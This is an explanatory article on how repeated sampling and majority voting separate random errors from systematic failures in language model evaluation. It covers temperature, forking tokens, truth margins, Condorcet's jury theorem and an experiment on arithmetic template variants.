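# How repeated sampling separates random errors from systematic failures in language models

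## Why the same model answers the same question differently

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, called the prompt, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. Repeated sampling means generating many answers to the same question and comparing them. Evaluators use it to find out whether a wrong answer happened by chance on one run or will happen again. Developers use it to get better answers by taking the most common one.

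### Drawing text one token at a time

Language models write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

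Most language model software has a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. According to the programming site Real Python, the software divides every token's score by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Raising T therefore shifts probability from the likeliest tokens to the less likely ones, and lowering it does the reverse. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the top token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. At T = 2, the top token has only 51% and the last has 19%.

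Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score every time. This is called greedy decoding, and in theory it produces the same text on every run. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests to one model, at temperature 0, to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a score, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling at once. When two tokens have almost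 equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one is higher. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Users of several 2026 models can't turn the temperature down. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests whenever the model's reasoning is on, and for GPT-6 Astra reasoning is always on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the setting can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom temperature but ignores it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Evaluators have to measure the variation between these models' answers because they can't turn it off.

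### How one early draw changes the final answer

Much of the variation is harmless. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to the question of where Feynman was born. But a random choice among plausible words can also turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing the text that comes before the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning, often a long one, before it gives a final answer. The software draws the reasoning token by token, in the same series of draws that produces the answer. Each token stays in the text once it is drawn, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on it.

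*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a model who the British head of state is, and the model begins by noting the current year. It then names Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021 and King Charles if it wrote 2024. By the time the model writes the name, there is hardly any uncertainty left, because the name depends on the year it has already written.

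Bigelow and colleagues call such points forking tokens. To find them, they had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question and then went back through it token by token. Wherever another token had been reasonably probable, they substituted it and had the model finish the text many times. They then compared the final answers across the alternatives. On one trivia question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most common for the first 33 tokens. At the 34th, the most common answer abruptly changed to Mia Sara, which was wrong. The experiment shows that a single token can have this effect, but not how often it does in current models, which write much longer reasoning than GPT-3.5 did.

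*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a more recent example of solutions diverging at a choice that looks trivial. It compares two solutions by a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to a school arithmetic problem about a birthday party. Both begin "There are 4 friends". In one, a comma comes next, and the model goes on to leave the birthday host out of the count. In the other, the next word is "invited", and the model includes the host and gets the answer right. The comma was the model's top choice, but "invited" was also among its top three. The paper offers three such cases as illustrations and makes no claim about how common they are.

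A language model is uncertain about the next token at only a minority of positions in a text. Researchers measure this uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In the reasoning that *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analyzed, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found, in a count over a million tokens, that the high-entropy tokens are largely connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus", and it treats them as the points where the reasoning can branch.

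This last step is doubtful, because a model may be about equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and then continue in exactly the same way after either. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the choice of connective between two thoughts is wide open although the content that follows is nearly settled, while in the middle of a calculation the wording is settled but the content is open. High entropy at a token therefore only suggests a fork, and confirming one requires generating the rest of the text from both branches, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

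Even rare slips add up over a long chain of steps. If a solution has 30 points at which the model has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of a clean run is 0.99^30, or about 74%. A model that can do every step of a problem may therefore still fail it about one time in four. Real models sometimes notice and correct an error, which raises the success rate, and their slips may not be independent.

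### Benchmarks and the per-question success rate

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of grading the answers, usually an answer key. A model's score is normally the share of questions it gets right. GSM8K, which is used in much of the research on repeated sampling, has 1,319 test questions on school arithmetic.

A *sample* is one complete answer that the model generates for a question, including its reasoning. Samples are independent when the model generates each one from the same prompt without access to the others. The *per-question success rate*, p, is the probability that a new sample answers a given question correctly, with the model, prompt and settings unchanged. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the same quantity as the average score the model would reach if someone asked it the question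 an infinite number of times. The model's score on any one occasion is that average plus a random component. Evaluators can't observe p directly, but if they draw 50 samples and find 40 correct, they can estimate it at 0.8.

The *single-sample score*, often written pass@1, is the share of benchmark questions that the model answers correctly when sampled once per question. It estimates the average of p over the questions. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond the Singular* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, but that it can be far off in any particular run. They drew 50 samples per question from four open models. On MuSR, a benchmark of 756 multi-step reasoning problems, the best and worst runs with one sample per question differed by 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the model.

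Their data also show why a single score leaves out so much. If every question had a p of either 0 or 1, the model would get the same questions right each time, and one sample per question would be enough to show which ones. On GSM8K, most questions did have a p near 0 or 1. On three harder benchmarks, the values of p were spread over the entire range, so for many questions the same model, given the same prompt, was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These were fairly small models, and the largest of the four, with 70 billion parameters, was the most consistent.

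### Errors that go away and errors that come back

Suppose a model is given two questions. The first is what eighteen pens cost if three pens cost $4, and the model gives the correct answer, $24, with p = 0.95. The second is how many days there are from February 27 to March 3 in the year 2100. The correct answer is four, because 2100 is not a leap year, but the model gives it with p = 0.2. In 70% of samples it answers five, having applied the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, and in the remaining 10% it gives some other answer.

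The model can get either question wrong on a given try, so a grader who sees one wrong answer to each cannot tell which error is random and which is systematic. More samples show the difference. Out of 100 samples, about 5 will be wrong on the pen question and about 80 on the date question, and most of those 80 will give the same wrong number. At these rates, both answers in a pair of samples will be wrong about once in 400 pairs for the pen question and nearly two times in three for the date question.

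A wrong answer about the pens is a *random error*, meaning a wrong sample on a question where the correct answer is still the model's most common answer. The date question produces a *systematic failure*, meaning that a wrong answer is at least as common as the correct one. The distinction depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on p. If the 80% of wrong samples had scattered over dozens of numbers, with none above a few percent, "four" would still have been the most common answer, and the errors would have been random.

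A benchmark might have 100 questions, 95 like the pen question and 5 like the date question. A run with one sample per question will produce, on average, 4.75 random errors and 4 systematic failures, for a score of about 91%. More than half of the wrong answers will be random errors, which don't show an evaluator what the model is bad at. If the evaluator runs the benchmark again and keeps only the questions the model failed both times, about 3.4 will remain on average, and 3.2 of them will be date questions. The second run raises the share of systematic failures from 46% to 93%. It also removes some systematic failures, because the model sometimes gets a date question right by luck.

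Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what stays the same between samples. A question's p depends on the model, prompt, sampling settings and grader, and changing any of these can move the question from one group to the other. A reminder of the leap-year rule in the prompt might raise p for the date question from 0.2 to 0.9. An error in the answer key would make a model that is always right appear to fail every time. Greedy decoding removes nearly all the randomness from sampling. The small Llama model's top choice was the comma, so under greedy decoding it would leave out the birthday host on almost every run, even if most random samples included the host. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with greedy decoding and 29.0% on average over 50 random samples.

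### From voting to filtering

The standard way to combine many samples is to take the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using randomly sampled reasoning paths. They expected different correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and mistaken ones to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The lower figure came from a single greedy answer, so the gain reflects the switch to random sampling as well as the vote. The vote did not help LaMDA-137B on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of a series of words, where the model scored 8.2% with or without it.

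Wang and colleagues wanted higher scores, but the same procedure can also filter errors. The *majority vote of K samples* is the answer that comes up most often among K independent samples, and it counts as the model's answer. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues describe an experiment on thousands of variants of simple arithmetic problems. They write that a larger K "filters out random errors", meaning failures due to incidental factors in a single generation, and amplifies the patterns of failure that persist across samples.

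Unlike their wording, which refers to causes that can't be observed directly, the definitions above refer to how often each answer occurs, which can be counted. In those terms, the claim is that as K grows, the mathematics of voting makes the vote almost always right on the pen question and almost always wrong on the date question, even though a single sample gave the right number of days one time in five.

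## How voting over more samples removes some failures and keeps others

How fast voting removes random errors depends on how often the model gives each answer. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives the exact rate.

### When all the wrong samples agree

Suppose the model gives only two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and each sample is correct with probability p. The number of correct samples among K independent ones then follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j correct samples is C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), where C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the K samples are correct. The vote fails if at most half of the samples are correct, so its failure probability is the sum of these terms for all j up to K/2. This counts a tie, which can occur only when K is even, as a failure, as Kim and colleagues do.

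Take three samples on a question with p = 0.8. The vote fails if no sample is correct, which has probability 0.2^3 = 0.008, or if exactly one is, which has probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2^2 = 0.096. The total is 0.104, about half the failure rate of a single sample. The same sum for other values gives these failure probabilities:

| Per-question success rate p | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
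| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

As the number of samples K grows, failures disappear if p, the chance that a single sample is right, is above 0.5, and become more frequent if p is below 0.5. To see why, suppose K is odd and two more samples are added. They can change the result only if one answer was ahead by a single vote and both new samples give the other answer. A change from wrong to right is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a change from right to wrong, because the other factors in the two probabilities cancel. At p = 0.8, helpful changes are four times as likely as harmful ones. At p = 0.4 they are only two thirds as likely, and at p = 0.5 the two are equally likely.

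Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows that the two extra votes change the probability of a correct result by exactly C(K, m) × (p(1 − p))^m × (2p − 1), where m = (K + 1)/2 is the smallest possible majority of the original K. Only the last factor can be negative, so its sign determines whether more votes help. At p = 0.8, going from one sample to three adds 0.096, going from three to five adds 0.046, and the gains keep shrinking. Liu also shows that if a coin toss settles ties, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it, so six samples do no better than five.

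### When the wrong answers differ

Most questions allow many wrong answers, and the correct answer can win with far fewer than half the votes when the wrong votes are split among them. If p = 0.3 and the other 70% of samples all give the same wrong number, a vote of five samples is right only 16% of the time. If the wrong samples are spread evenly over seven numbers, at 10% each, the vote of five is right about 43% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 100 samples, the vote is right less than 0.1% of the time in the first case and at least 96% of the time in the second.

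The outcome thus depends on p and on the *wrong-answer concentration*, which is the share of a question's wrong samples that give its most common wrong answer. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, combine the two in a quantity they call the *truth margin*:

truth margin = p − concentration × (1 − p)

The subtracted term is the expected vote share of the most common wrong answer, so the margin is the correct answer's expected lead over that answer. In the example, the margin is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when all wrong samples agree and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when they scatter. For the leap-year question, with p = 0.2 and 70% of all samples giving the same wrong answer, the concentration is 7/8 and the margin is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

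A question's errors are random if its margin is positive and systematic if the margin is zero or negative. Rearranging the formula shows that the margin is positive when p is greater than concentration/(1 + concentration). If all wrong samples agree, the concentration is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, as in the table above. If half of them agree, the threshold drops to one third. Shen and Yao note that the concentration has a minimum on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few wrong options. With four options, the concentration is at least one third, so p must be above 0.25, the rate of blind guessing, even when the wrong samples are split evenly.

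Shen and Yao prove that a vote over enough samples is almost always right if the margin D is positive and almost always wrong if D is negative. Their proof compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. A sample scores +1 if it is correct, −1 if it gives that wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The sum of the scores is the correct answer's lead. On average the sum grows in proportion to K, while its chance fluctuations grow only like the square root of K. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, turns this into bounds on the probabilities that shrink exponentially as K grows. If D is positive and there are A possible answers, the vote fails with probability at most (A − 1) × exp(−K × D²/2). If D is negative, the vote is right with probability at most exp(−K × D²/2).

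These limits hold for any distribution of answers, but for most questions they are far too loose. For the question with p = 0.3 and scattered wrong answers, Shen and Yao's formula only guarantees that a vote of 100 samples fails less than 95% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a tighter limit by replacing D²/2 with (√p − √w)², where w is the probability of the wrong answer being compared with the correct one. The paper states this limit for a wrong answer that is more common than the correct one, but the same argument works when the correct answer is more common. It lowers the limit for this example from 95% to about 3%, and every 13 further samples halve it again.

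The formula for the margin doesn't include K, so more samples can make a question's result more certain, but, as Shen and Yao point out, they can't move the question across the line. Moving it requires changing the model, the prompt or the settings.

In some real data, wrong answers are scattered enough that voting often picks the correct answer even when most samples are wrong. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH-500 benchmark). The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45% of them. Voting accuracy leveled off at that figure after about 64 samples. The model was wrong more often than right on more than half of the problems that voting could solve. A rule that treated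 p = 0.5 as the line between random and systematic failures would have misclassified all of these as systematic. How far this applies to other models depends on how concentrated their wrong answers are, and Shen and Yao found them strongly concentrated in several reasoning models.

### A benchmark with both types of question

A benchmark mixes questions on both sides of the line, and its overall score hides what happens to each. Take 950 questions with p = 0.95 and 50 questions with p = 0.2, and let the wrong samples on each question all agree. The expected results are:

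| | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 950 questions (random errors) | 47.5 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| Failures on the 50 questions (systematic failures) | 40 | 47.1 | 49.8 |
| Accuracy | 91.3% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Systematic share of all failures | 46% | 98% | almost 100% |

Accuracy rises by four points between one sample and five because the vote removes nearly all the random errors. It falls slightly between five and fifteen because only about one random error is left to remove, while the vote turns nearly three more of the 50 hard questions from lucky successes into failures.

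Five samples give the highest score here. Fifteen are better for an evaluator looking for the model's weaknesses, even though the score is lower, because the list of failures then contains nearly all 50 hard questions and nothing else. With one sample per question, the list has 87 or 88 entries on average, more than half of them random errors, and ten of the hard questions are missing.

The turning point occurs because the two groups settle at different speeds. The gain on the 950 questions is 8.5 times the loss on the 50 when going from one sample to three, 2.5 times the loss from three to five, and only 0.75 times the loss from five to seven. In Liu's formula, each step multiplies a question's change by a factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for p = 0.95 and 0.16 for p = 0.2. The effect on the easy questions therefore shrinks more than three times as fast per step, because the vote has already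 settled nearly all of them.

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the best number of votes in a mixture of two such groups. For this example it gives 5.5, which is consistent with the best odd number, 5. In their simulations, the predicted best number matched the observed one for every mixture they tried. Their theorem on when accuracy rises, falls or reverses with more votes has two conditions swapped in print, and would wrongly class this benchmark as one where accuracy only rises, but the formula for the peak is correct.

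The research began with an unexpected result. When GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark, the accuracy of the vote first rose with the number of samples and then fell. The same happened on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts, as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000. Splitting the questions by whether the correct answer was the most common one explained the pattern, since accuracy rose steadily in the group where it was and fell steadily in the other. On one of the difficult claims, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict in 34% of samples and a particular wrong one in 56%. With this margin of −0.22, a large vote would almost never be correct.

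Accuracy can also fall first and recover later. This happens if voting settles quickly on the questions below the line but slowly on those just above it. Chen and colleagues produced this pattern in a simulation with success rates of 0.65 and 0.1.

A single-sample score doesn't show which pattern a benchmark will follow. Liu draws five curves that all start at 75% accuracy with one vote. One stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one dips before passing its starting value, and one rises before falling. Simple mixtures of questions can produce very different endpoints, again with two possible answers per question. If every question has p = 0.75, voting takes the score toward 100%. If the model always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, the score stays at 75%. If it always gets 60% of them right and has p = 0.375 on the other 40%, the average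 single-sample score is still 75%, but voting over many samples brings it toward 60%.

The early part of the curve also doesn't determine how accurate voting will be with more samples. Liu proves that two sets of questions can produce the same distribution of correct counts with a fixed number of samples per question, yet give different accuracies when more samples vote. Telling them apart requires drawing more samples for each question, because testing more questions doesn't help.

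Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared voting with single samples on 198 hard science questions, using two small models. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its success rate on 56.6% of the questions. It raised the Llama model's average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered its success rate on 65.7% of them. The largest drop on a single question was 47 points, while the success rate on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points.

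The margin explains this imbalance. A question with a negative margin has a p below 0.5, so voting can lower its success rate by less than 50 points. A question whose wrong answers scatter can start at p = 0.3 and gain 70 points. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many smaller losses. Voting "backfires" on questions with negative margins if the aim is to answer each question correctly. For an evaluator, voting is working as a filter when it lowers the success rates on those questions, because the model's most common answer to them was wrong from the start.

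### Voting changes the quantity being measured

Averaging is the other common way to use K samples per question. The evaluator grades every sample separately and reports the share that is correct. Averaging more samples gives a more precise estimate of the same number, the mean of p over the questions. As K grows, the score from voting instead approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

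In the benchmark of a thousand questions, the expected average is 91.25% for any K. The random error around it shrinks as K grows, because the part of the variance that comes from sampling is proportional to 1/K. The score typically lands within about 0.7 points of 91.25% with one sample per question, and within about 0.2 points with fifteen. Taking the most common of fifteen answers to each question gives an expected score of 95.0%. This doesn't correct the 91.25% figure, which is still what a user who asks each question once should expect on average.

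A model's average accuracy and its accuracy under voting can be far apart. In Bay and Yearick's data, the small Llama model averaged about 27%, while voting reached 45%. At least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems. All three figures come from the same samples. Comparing one model's vote with another model's average would be a mistake, and so would taking the rise from 27% to 45% as a sign that the average was just imprecise.

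Bay and Yearick call the vote's limit the "modal ceiling", after the mode, or most common value. Once the vote has settled on every question, further samples do not change the result. Averages have no such ceiling because their expected value is the same for any number of samples.

The difference between averaging and voting also matters for finding failures. Averaging counts random errors at their true rate, giving a success rate of about 0.95 on each of the 950 questions and about 0.2 on each of the 50. Voting reduces each question to right or wrong, which hides how often the model fails on it. An evaluator who keeps the individual samples can report both results, since the counts that decide the vote also estimate p.

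### Close calls stay uncertain

The exponential limits give little help when the margin is close to zero. If all wrong samples agree and p = 0.52, the correct answer is the most common one, so the errors are random by definition. But a vote of 15 samples still fails 44% of the time, a vote of 101 about 34%, and a vote of 1,001 about 10%. If p is 0.48 instead, the errors are systematic, yet a vote of 15 samples is still right 44% of the time, so the two questions look almost the same with 15 samples.

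*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Google's Minerva model, estimates how many samples it takes to identify the leading answer with 95% confidence. When the two most common answers have probabilities p1 and p2, both near one half, the number is roughly 4/(p1 − p2)². A lead (p1 − p2) of 0.5 takes 16 samples, a lead of 0.1 takes 400, and a lead of 0.02 takes 10,000. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed, because the lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of samples while the chance fluctuations grow with its square root.

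One narrow vote is also weak evidence about whether p is above or below 0.5. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether p is 0.52 or 0.48 and finds 8 correct samples out of 15. Seven correct and seven wrong samples cancel out, since they are equally probable under both values. That leaves one correct sample, which is only 1.08 times as likely under 0.52 as under 0.48. A vote of 15 to 0 would be much stronger evidence, but it is rare when p is this close to 0.5.

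For this reason, a failed vote doesn't prove that a failure is systematic. At K = 5 in the example above, about one of the 48 failed questions was a random error on a question with p = 0.95. On a benchmark with many questions near p = 0.5, a larger share of the failures would be random, and removing them would take more samples. These questions also keep changing the overall accuracy after the clear cases have settled. In Liu's formula, p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the changes fade most slowly near that value.

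### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the binomial result in 1785 as a theorem about groups choosing between two options. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then a larger group is more likely to decide correctly, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

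For people, independence is the hard condition to meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters can be statistically dependent even if they never speak to each other. Jurors who hear the same lying witness, for example, tend to make the same mistake. Statisticians deal with this by asking whether votes are independent given their common causes, such as the witness, the evidence and everything else the jurors share. But in a case with a convincing liar, each juror may be more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails.

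Repeated sampling has the same difficulty in a simpler form, because the common causes (the question, the prompt and the model) stay fixed. The software draws each sample afresh, so the samples are almost automatically independent given these causes. Bay and Yearick tested this by comparing five separate sampling sessions with the same model and settings. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by hardly more than chance would produce, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007. The competence assumption can still fail, because on some questions the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one.

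A model's errors can be independent across repeated samples for one question and still be correlated when samples for many questions are pooled. For a fixed question, one wrong sample doesn't change the probability that the next is wrong. If the question is drawn at random, a wrong first sample is evidence that the question is hard, which makes a wrong second sample more likely. Shen and Yao can therefore write that errors are correlated across repeated samples and still treat the samples as independent in their proof. When Bay and Yearick pooled the samples for all 500 problems, they found a correlation of 0.40, almost all of it from differences in difficulty.

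Ignoring those differences leads to large mistakes. The thousand-question benchmark has an average success rate of 91.25%. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that average gives about 6 failures with five samples per question and almost none with fifteen, but the correct figures are 48 and 50.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that allows for such differences. It requires only that competence be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. For example, success rates of 0.8 must be at least as common as success rates of 0.2. Larger groups are still more reliable under this condition, but their accuracy approaches a value below 100% if the voters tend to be wrong on any problems. The benchmark with 950 and 50 questions does not meet the condition, because it has 50 questions at 0.2 and none at 0.8,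 so accuracy on it can dip as more samples are added. *Jury Theorems* also cites an extension by List and Goodin (2001) to more than two options, in which the correct option needs only to be more likely than each wrong one, which is the same as having a positive truth margin.

Samples can still lose their independence if they have access to each other's answers. Shen and Yao analyze the case where every sample is given the same proposed answer and repeats it with some probability. A correct proposal raises the margin and a wrong one lowers it. If the correct answer has a margin of 0.2 over the wrong one proposed, repeating the proposal more than one time in six makes the margin negative. With a single fixed proposal, the votes remain independent but come from a changed distribution. If the proposal is a random earlier sample, the later votes all depend on that sample, and counting them as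 separate evidence overstates how much the evaluator knows.

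## Testing the effect on thousands of variants of one arithmetic problem

A benchmark usually contains one version of each question, so when a model keeps failing one, an evaluator can't tell whether the numbers, the names or the type of problem causes the failures. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of a single problem and recorded which ones still produced wrong answers as the vote included more samples. Their experiment tests whether voting removes failures at the rate the binomial calculation suggests, and whether the remaining failures have anything in common.

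### Nine templates and three models

The problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a collection of templates made by replacing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems with blanks. According to *LPDS* (2026), which also uses them, each of the 100 templates comes from a different GSM8K problem and has its own solution procedure. Kim and colleagues built nine templates in this style, with wider ranges of values.

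One of them, template 6, asks how much fruit a farmer can harvest in a year, given the size of the field, the number of fruits per unit of area and the number of months between harvests. Its parameters are the blanks, which can be filled with five names, three fruits, two units of area, nine field sizes, 60 densities and five harvest intervals, making 81,000 versions. A formula computes the right answer to each, which avoids the mistakes a handwritten answer key might contain, though a badly worded template could still mislead a model.

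The three models are small: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model specialized in mathematics; gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For every version of a problem, the researchers stored 16 answers from Qwen, 40 from gpt-oss and 32 from Gemini. Gemini's answers for the harvest template alone number about 2.6 million. To simulate a vote, they drew K answers at random from one model's stored answers to a version, putting each one back before the next draw, so the same answer could be counted more than once.

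### Failure rates with more votes

The table shows failure rates, in percent, for ten of the 18 model-template combinations in which the researchers found failures. They used K = 4, 8 and 16 for Qwen and Gemini, and K = 8, 16 and 24 for gpt-oss. They give no rates for single samples.

| Model and template | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvest (6) | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.095 | |
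| Gemini, length of fish (0) | 0.27 | 0.072 | 0.033 | |
| Gemini, popcorn (4) | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | |
| Qwen, sugar and water (5) | 0.30 | 0.074 | 0.020 | |
| Qwen, fog (1) | 0.18 | 0.043 | 0.022 | |
| Qwen, harvest (6) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | |
| Qwen, popcorn (4) | 7.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | |
| Qwen, dice (2) | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.2 | |
| gpt-oss, juggling (7) | | 0.14 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| gpt-oss, dice (2) | | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

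Every rate falls, but by very different amounts. Between 4 and 16 votes, Gemini's failure rate on the harvest template drops from 0.87% to 0.095%, about a ninth as high, while Qwen's rate on the dice template only drops from 12.5% to 7.2%. One dice problem, for example, is to find how many percentage points more likely a 1,100-sided die is to land above 22 than to land on two even numbers in a row. Most of Gemini's harvest failures with 4 votes therefore came from random errors in a few samples, while most of Qwen's dice failures were systematic or close to it. The dice rate was still falling between 8 and 16 votes, so a larger vote would probably have lowered it further.

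Part of the drop after K = 4 comes from counting ties as failures. If a question has p = 0.95 and all its wrong samples agree, a majority vote over four samples fails 1.4% of the time, and a vote over three fails about half as often.

Kim and colleagues describe all the models' error rates as well below 1%. This is true for most templates, but not for Qwen on the dice and popcorn problems, gpt-oss on the dice problems, or Gemini on the popcorn problems.

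### Measuring concentration with total variation distance

To see whether the remaining failures share particular numbers, the researchers counted how many of them occurred at each value of each parameter. They then compared these counts with a perfectly even spread, using a measure called total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

distance = ½ × Σ |share of failures at value i − 1/n|

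where n is the number of values the parameter can take. The result is the share of failures that would have to move to a different value to make the spread even. It is 0 if the failures are already even. If they all fall on one of nine field sizes, eight ninths of them would have to move, so the distance is 0.889, the highest possible for nine values. With 60 values the maximum is 0.983.

At the largest K for each model, the most uneven parameter had a distance of at least 0.85 in nine of the 17 combinations that still had failures. The distances mostly rose with K. The largest distance rose from 0.629 at K = 4 to 0.914 at K = 16 for Qwen on the fog template, and from 0.708 at K = 8 to 0.933 at K = 24 for gpt-oss on the fish template.

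The popcorn template is the main exception. Qwen's largest distance on it was 0.324 at K = 4, 0.347 at K = 8 and 0.339 at K = 16, and Gemini's was only 0.208 at K = 16. The problem takes several steps, because the model must work out how many kernels pop in each stage of cooking. Both models fail on a few percent of all versions, and these failures are spread over many values.

Gemini's results on the harvest template show the filtering most clearly. At K = 16, the distances for field size and density were 0.889 and 0.983, the highest possible values, so nearly all the failures had the same field size, 35, and the same density, 43. That combination occurs in 150 of the 81,000 versions, or 0.185%. At K = 4 the failure rate was 0.87%, so even if Gemini had failed all 150 every time, they would have made up only about a fifth of its failures. Almost all the failures on other versions were gone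 at K = 16.

The same figures show that a vote of 16 fails only about half the time on the 150 versions with 35 × 43. The failure rate over all versions is 0.095%, and nearly all the failures fall on these 150, which make up 0.185% of the total. Either the wrong answer leads on some of the 150 versions and the right one on others, or the two are nearly tied on most of them.

### The step that goes wrong

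Kim and colleagues report three cases in which one parameter value accounts for most of the failures:

| Model and template | Value | Share of failures | Share if even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar and water | 1 part water | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss, juggling | fraction 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini, harvest | field size 35 | 81% | 11% |

The 81% for Gemini evidently comes from a vote over fewer than 16 samples, since the distance at K = 16 implies a share close to 100%.

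In the first case, Qwen has to split 736 "teaspoons of sugar and cups of water" in the ratio 15 to 1. The correct answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. In three of the four solutions that the paper prints, Qwen converts the cups into teaspoons and arrives at 360. It also gets the conversion wrong, assuming 16 teaspoons to a cup instead of 48, although one solution states that a cup has 16 tablespoons of three teaspoons each. The wording of the template, which adds teaspoons to cups, may contribute to the mistake.

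The other two are errors in arithmetic. In the juggling problem, gpt-oss has to calculate two sevenths of 84 balls but writes 12, which is one seventh. Gemini often gives 35 × 43 as 1,495 instead of 1,505. The researchers don't explain why these numbers cause errors when similar ones don't.

Some of the other printed solutions show how a choice early in the reasoning decides the result. On the fog template, Qwen has to work out how long fog takes to cover 28 miles if it covers 4 miles in 33 minutes. Five of its eight solutions multiply 8.25 minutes per mile by 28 in one step and get 229.5. Two others divide the distance into seven stretches of 33 minutes and get the right answer, 231. The last one also gets 231, by multiplying 8.25 by 28 in parts.

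A misreading can recur as reliably as a miscalculation. One problem compares a 1,920-foot whale with twelve remoras (fish that attach themselves to larger animals) whose combined length is 192 feet. In five of eight solutions, gpt-oss copies the whale's length as 192 feet and concludes that the remoras are 100% as long as the whale. In another problem, 57 eggs have to go on 7 tables with room for 7 eggs each, which leaves 8 eggs over. In six of eight solutions, gpt-oss computes the remainder of 57 divided by 7, which is 1, without accounting for the limit of seven tables.

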